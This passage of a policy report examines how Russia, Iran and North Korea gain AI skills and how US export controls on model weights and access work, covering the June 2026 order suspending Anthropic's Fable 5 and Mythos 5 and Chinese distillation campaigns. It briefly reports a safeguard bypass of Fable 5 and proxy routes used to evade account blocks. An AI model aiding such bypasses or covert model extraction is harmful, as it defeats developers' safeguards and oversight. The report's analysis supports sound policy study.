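Russia has been collecting such film systematically since 2025. Its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflict. The system the army showed him automatically gathers reports from drone crews and links each pilot's footage to a personal number, so that crews can't claim each other's hits. The same material trains AI models and shows instructors which pilots are improving. Iran and North Korea can download the same networks as Russia, but they have no comparable archive of a drone war unless Russia shares part of its own.

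Testing also takes people who know the subject. When Yandex wrote exam questions in medicine and law to check its model, a second expert answered each one without seeing the first expert's answer. The reviews corrected about a fifth of the original questions or answers. An army testing a target-recognition model needs the same care, and must also find out how the model behaves in fog, when targets are camouflaged or when the enemy changes its vehicles.

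Even well-funded customers have failed to integrate language models into their systems. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, hired a company in Kazan to build Spider, an AI system that would collect news from the open internet, combine it with secret files on a separate closed network, and forecast protests. The company could not build a stable service connecting the two networks and a language model, and the project stopped, although good language models were free to download throughout. The company won its state contracts through connections with former officials, so the failure may reflect how the FSB chose its suppliers more than a shortage of skill in Russia.

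| Step | What anyone can get | What a state must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights on public sites | A few good chips |
| Method | Papers, code and worked recipes | Judgement about which recipe fits, and why a run fails |
| Data | General text, images and instructions | Battlefield footage, secret files, local languages |
| Testing | Public tests | Experts who know what a wrong answer looks like |
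| Integration | General software tools | Access to the equipment and the people who use it |

### AI tools that replace some of the skill

Software increasingly does work that used to need an experienced engineer. In T-Bank's project, larger models wrote the sample answers and other models graded them, a form of distillation. Yandex used language models to grade most of its tests, after checking their grades against human judgements. The Insider reports that North Korean programmers once needed to be extremely skilled to write complex malicious software, and that language models now automate much of the coding.

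A Russian state aviation research centre has built similar help into Platform-GNS, a program for the country's arms industry. It takes a user through preparing images, training a recognition network, testing it and installing it on a device. Its graphical interface requires no programming, so non-specialists can carry out a specialist's routine, as they can with the PCR machine. Defence companies, military organisations and schools get the program free, and its developers planned to add language-model assistants in 2025 and 2026.

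These examples show that AI tools can write code, produce training examples and mark answers. The examples are weaker evidence that a beginner could run a whole project, since experienced teams designed T-Bank's and Yandex's pipelines. The tools can't collect footage from a front line or get two secret networks to exchange data, and the FSB's project failed at that exchange. An inexperienced team in Iran or North Korea would probably gain more from the tools than Yandex does, but then be held up by data collection and integration.

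### How people carry the skill

The states also exchange people. *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two countries' education chiefs agreed to expand exchanges in AI and opened a Russian-language centre in Pyongyang. Around the same time, the two governments exchanged delegations on IT and law enforcement. Students who learn Russian can follow lectures in Moscow and use Russian tools, but the agreement doesn't show how many will travel or what they will learn.

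Depending on its content, an AI course for North Koreans could breach the UN's 2016 limits on teaching them specialised subjects, but Russia already ignores the ban on North Korean labour. North Koreans would learn more about AI in China, where they once studied rocket design, because Chinese universities have far more AI expertise than Russian ones.

Another agreement, a pact between the FSB and North Korea's State Intelligence Bureau to protect each other's classified information, may matter more for weapons. *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* (Bremer, 2026) reports that the pact covers Russia's highest level of secrecy, which Moscow rarely includes in such agreements. Two governments need such rules before they can confidently share drone footage or military software, so the pact's scope suggests that they expect to share something sensitive. It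 does not prove that Russia has handed anything over.

North Korea's IT workers learn differently, through jobs at dozens of leading European companies, where they can see internal systems and trade secrets. Those who do real programming also get practical training in current methods at their employers' expense. Their main task is to earn money, but some presumably take that experience home eventually.

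Skilled people have also left Russia. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands, and the company has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that a company based in Russia could not have won such a deal, partly because no global corporation would let Russian state agencies see its data. The Russian government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. It will need many of them just to replace those who emigrated.

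In Russia, training helps the army absorb new technology. Volunteers ran drone schools in about 20 cities, taught the latest software and passed soldiers' complaints back to the engineers. The defence ministry later copied them with its Rubicon centre, whose pilots fight and set up schools near the front. Bondar considers this training more decisive than the hardware. Iran and North Korea could copy the schools, but North Korea would have far less experience of its own to teach from unless its soldiers and workers bring it back from Russia.

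Russia's best-documented transfer of AI-related skill to Iran is in surveillance. Russia shared technology with the Iranian mobile operator Ariantel to help Tehran build its own version of SORM, the system the FSB uses to record calls and internet traffic. FindFace, a facial recognition program from the Russian company NtechLab, has also appeared in Iran. Russian agencies already used both, so Iran could buy or copy a working system along with advice on how to run it.

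### Distrust among the partners

Suspicion limits how much of their best technology the four states share with each other. *U.S. Adversaries Deepening Defense-Industrial Integration, Dual-Use Technology Transfers* (2026), a US Army study, traces much of the friction between Russia and China to decades of Chinese copying. China developed its J-11B fighter from Russia's Su-27 and its HQ-9 air-defence missile from the Russian S-300. Russia and China also have different goals and timescales, and institutions in both countries resist opening up to foreigners.

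North Korea is the most guarded. It accepts parts, materials and advice from almost any partner but insists on controlling how it uses them. The Army study found little sign that it was moving towards joint development or licensed production of advanced weapons. It has reason to be careful with China, which restricted jet fuel exports after the 2016 nuclear test. Iran is less able to refuse help because Israeli strikes in October 2024 destroyed the mixers it uses to make solid rocket fuel, and its own industry cannot replace them.

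Partners that distrust each other have still cooperated when one badly needed something. Chinese drone experts worked with the Russian arms maker Kupol, first in China and then at its base in Izhevsk, and have made more than six visits to Russia since 2024. Russia in turn agreed to give China training and equipment for landing troops from the air.

Open-weight models largely avoid the problem because the supplier does not have to trust the user. Alibaba has already released Qwen to everyone, including its American competitors, and loses nothing when Yandex or T-Bank builds on it. The user takes more risk than the supplier. In early 2025 somebody spread a doctored copy of AlpineQuest, a hiking-map app that Russian soldiers used for targeting, and it secretly sent out their locations and contacts. A model could likewise contain hidden faults. If a foreign developer stops publishing, a state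 that relies on its models keeps the versions it has but gets no improvements.

Distrust is likely to matter most for unpublished material, such as Russia's drone footage and the weights of models trained on it. If Moscow sent Tehran or Pyongyang a copy, it could not take the copy back or stop the recipient from passing it on to China. A cautious supplier could instead sell a finished drone with the software locked inside, or invite foreign engineers to work in Russia under the new secrecy rules. Either would give the recipient less than the files would.

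## Controls on model weights and on access to models

If Moscow gives Tehran a model trained on Russian drone footage, only Russian law applies. Western governments can restrict what their own companies hold, either by controlling transfers of a model's weights or by controlling use of a model that stays on its owner's computers. Export law was written for things that cross a border, so it suits transfers of weights much better than remote use.

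### Software, technology and the public domain

An export official can treat an AI model as software or as technology, according to Kolja Brockmann's 2026 analysis for SIPRI. Software needs a licence if it is on a control list or was specially designed or modified to develop, make or use a listed item. Technology is information needed to develop, make or use a product, and it needs a licence only if a listed item could not reach its controlled performance without that information. Many governments take these definitions from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among supplier states on exports of arms and dual-use goods.

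Most AI models pass neither test, because their developers built them for general use. Brockmann suggests looking at how a developer made the model. A basic learning algorithm has too many uses to qualify, but labelled training data are a better guide to a model's purpose. YOLOv5, the public network behind the V2U drone's software, would not qualify, but a version trained on footage of armoured vehicles for an attack drone is much more likely to count as specially modified. Arms makers often collect their own training data, which makes such cases easier to classify.

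Both categories generally exempt anything in the public domain. The usual reasons, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, are that controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict research and public debate. The exemption covers open-weight models, so engineers in Russia and Iran can lawfully get them from American and European developers as well as Chinese ones.

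Unlisted items can still fall under catch-all controls. The common international version covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. Russia is under no such embargo, so only national rules that go further restrict exports for military use there. A catch-all control also requires the seller to know, or be told by an official, who the buyer is. Nobody knows this when a stranger downloads a file from a public site.

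Enforcement is hard even for private transfers. Uploads don't pass through customs, so authorities have to audit companies and search their computers, and some researchers don't realise that they are exporters. The missile regime has the same weakness in controlling know-how. Brockmann proposes adding technologies such as facial recognition to the control lists and widening controls on military users. But Wassenaar members adopt new entries by consensus, so Russia, a founding member, can block them.

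### The rule of January 2025

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also covered chips, BIS tried a simpler test for models, based on the number of operations used in training. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. By the formula used earlier, that is about 16 times the operations needed to train a 70-billion-weight model, or roughly what 96,000 high-end 2023 chips could perform in a month.

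Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move these weights without a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo. Under the rule, the United States also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, and over fine-tuned versions of controlled models.

Open-weight models were exempt. The full text, BIS (2025), adds that its conditions for data centres do not "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send a very large model to a customer in Vietnam, but not to publish its weights. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even above the threshold. Each time a developer published a stronger open-weight model, the rule would have stopped covering the closed models weaker than it.

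On 13 May 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026).

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer and that outsiders had often overestimated how many operations the models took, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported.

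The count includes the later stages of training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reader replied that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more.

If the rule had survived unchanged, it would have missed most of a leading company's new models and perhaps covered only the strongest. One could argue that this was its purpose. But officials who relied on public estimates would have overestimated its coverage, and only the developer knew how many operations it had used in training. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but any fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year as developers learn to train more efficiently.

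Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies use it to set voluntary limits. Pretraining loss reflects a model's ability more closely than an operation count does, but it leaves out the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

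### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners who defend computer systems could use it.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreigner. The order covered "any destination worldwide" and any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check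 its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS regulation lets the agency require licences where goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power to impose interim controls under the 2018 law.

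Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might get Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable.

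Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own risk assessment. He also said that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licences (S&P Global (2026)).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow, essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that recalling a model for this would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

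Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the one working attack that Fable 5 had produced, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

How much these tests prove depends on what the control is for. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controlling what a model adds to an adversary's existing options from controlling any dangerous ability, however common. If the aim is to deny China something new, Anthropic's evidence is strong for Fable 5, because a Chinese model could already do the same. It is weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked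 group had used Mythos and that officials feared the group could copy the model's abilities. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this with the company.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings of misuse and computing power for testing.

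The order changed how an American company deals with its own government, but nobody has published evidence that the order prevented a foreign intelligence service from obtaining anything.

### Whether using a model is an export

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but customers of Fable 5 never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the fault.

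Controls could also target a model's answers. US law controls technical information by its content, whether a person or a program wrote it. The Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers, and each model produced information that probably counted as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers. Just Security argues that the company running the model would be the exporter, and that an answer written for one user does not count as published. If so, developers may already be breaking the law, since they often can't tell a user's location or nationality.

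Lutnick's order went further by treating any use of the model as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and according to Mayer Brown, BIS still has those opinions on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the sale of chips to the data centre.

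Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes an argument the government could make, that use amounts to release because a user who asks enough questions can train a copy. With a lot of work, engineers can also reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software. That looks weak, because the public could use Fable 5 but never had a copy.

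Mayer Brown called the order unprecedented in reach because it used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the order a week later. Kessler told the committee that BIS could use its powers again if other developers stayed outside the government's voluntary reviews of new models. Developers therefore have reason to take part in the reviews, whether or not a court would have upheld the order.

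### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a developer gain some of a closed model's ability by training on its answers, without its weights. The developer still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it, but a modest number of answers can be enough. T-Bank, which drew on open-weight models, needed fewer than four million to fine-tune T-pro 2.0.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, in millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A few billion tokens is at most about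 a thousandth of the text used to train a large model from scratch, but it is plenty for fine-tuning.

According to US intelligence agencies, six Chinese AI companies bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. The companies also sent requests through resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. They designed some requests to draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They also listed the American models that each company had targeted (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*), but their summary gives the amount of data only for all six together. The American developers hold account records that could confirm these claims.

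The US had made similar accusations before. In April the State Department told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied the earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights" (TechRadar, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The US agencies agree that distillation is generally a legitimate method, but they object to companies that hide who they are and break the American developers' terms of use.

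The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese companies' progress. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy and say it saves them a great deal of time and money. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

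DeepSeek's recent experience supports the second view. According to Lawfare, the company delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's. A Chinese technology blogger blamed the model's inability to handle images on shortages of computing power and cash. If answers from American models were enough to build a leading model, chips would not have held DeepSeek back so much. Chinese developers also publish original methods, some of which Yandex used in its own model. Distillation probably helps them most in the later stages of training, where a few million good examples can improve a model considerably.

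These companies publish many of their models, so anything they learn this way can spread to others. If the accusation against Alibaba is correct, some of the ability T-Bank got from Qwen originally came from American models that Russian companies could not easily buy.

### Stolen weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The report about the China-linked group concerned use of Mythos, not possession of its weights. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

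The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An intelligence agency that does notice may keep quiet to protect its sources, as the CIA did for years with Khan's network. The most valuable targets are also models the public has never used. Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the newest is clearly stronger than anything the company sells.

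Export licensing does not stop theft. The January 2025 rule would have helped indirectly, because it set security conditions for foreign data centres that held controlled weights. They had to keep the weights on separate machines, limit how fast data could leave, and specially protect any connection fast enough to carry the weights out within six months. For the 140-gigabyte model described earlier, that means any connection faster than about 9 kilobytes a second, less than a thousandth of the speed of a 100-megabit line. BIS dropped these conditions along with the rest of the rule.

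### Whom the rules can reach

BIS has real power over American developers. One letter from the agency removed Anthropic's two best models from the world market within a few hours.

Washington has much less power over a Chinese developer than over an American one. The January 2025 rule claimed authority over closed weights trained anywhere on American-designed chips, but companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could have escaped it by publishing their weights. Washington can still restrict their supply of chips or blacklist them. However, BIS added nobody to its export blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures cited by S&P Global. American developers can close accounts that they catch distilling their models, but proxy services are set up to replace closed accounts with new ones.

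These rules constrain a sanctioned state only where an American company can recognise the user. North Korean IT workers use commercial AI services under false names, so another licence requirement won't stop them unless the company checks who they are. During the June shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship. Identity checks would catch careless users, but North Koreans have passed job interviews with forged identities. As with rented chips, the company can at least cut off a user it has identified.

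A user blocked from closed models can still run a downloaded one. In its report on V4, DeepSeek estimated that this open-weight model was three to six months behind the best in the world. If that is right, even a perfect block on American closed models would keep a skilled team in Tehran or Pyongyang only three to six months behind, provided it had the chips to run V4.
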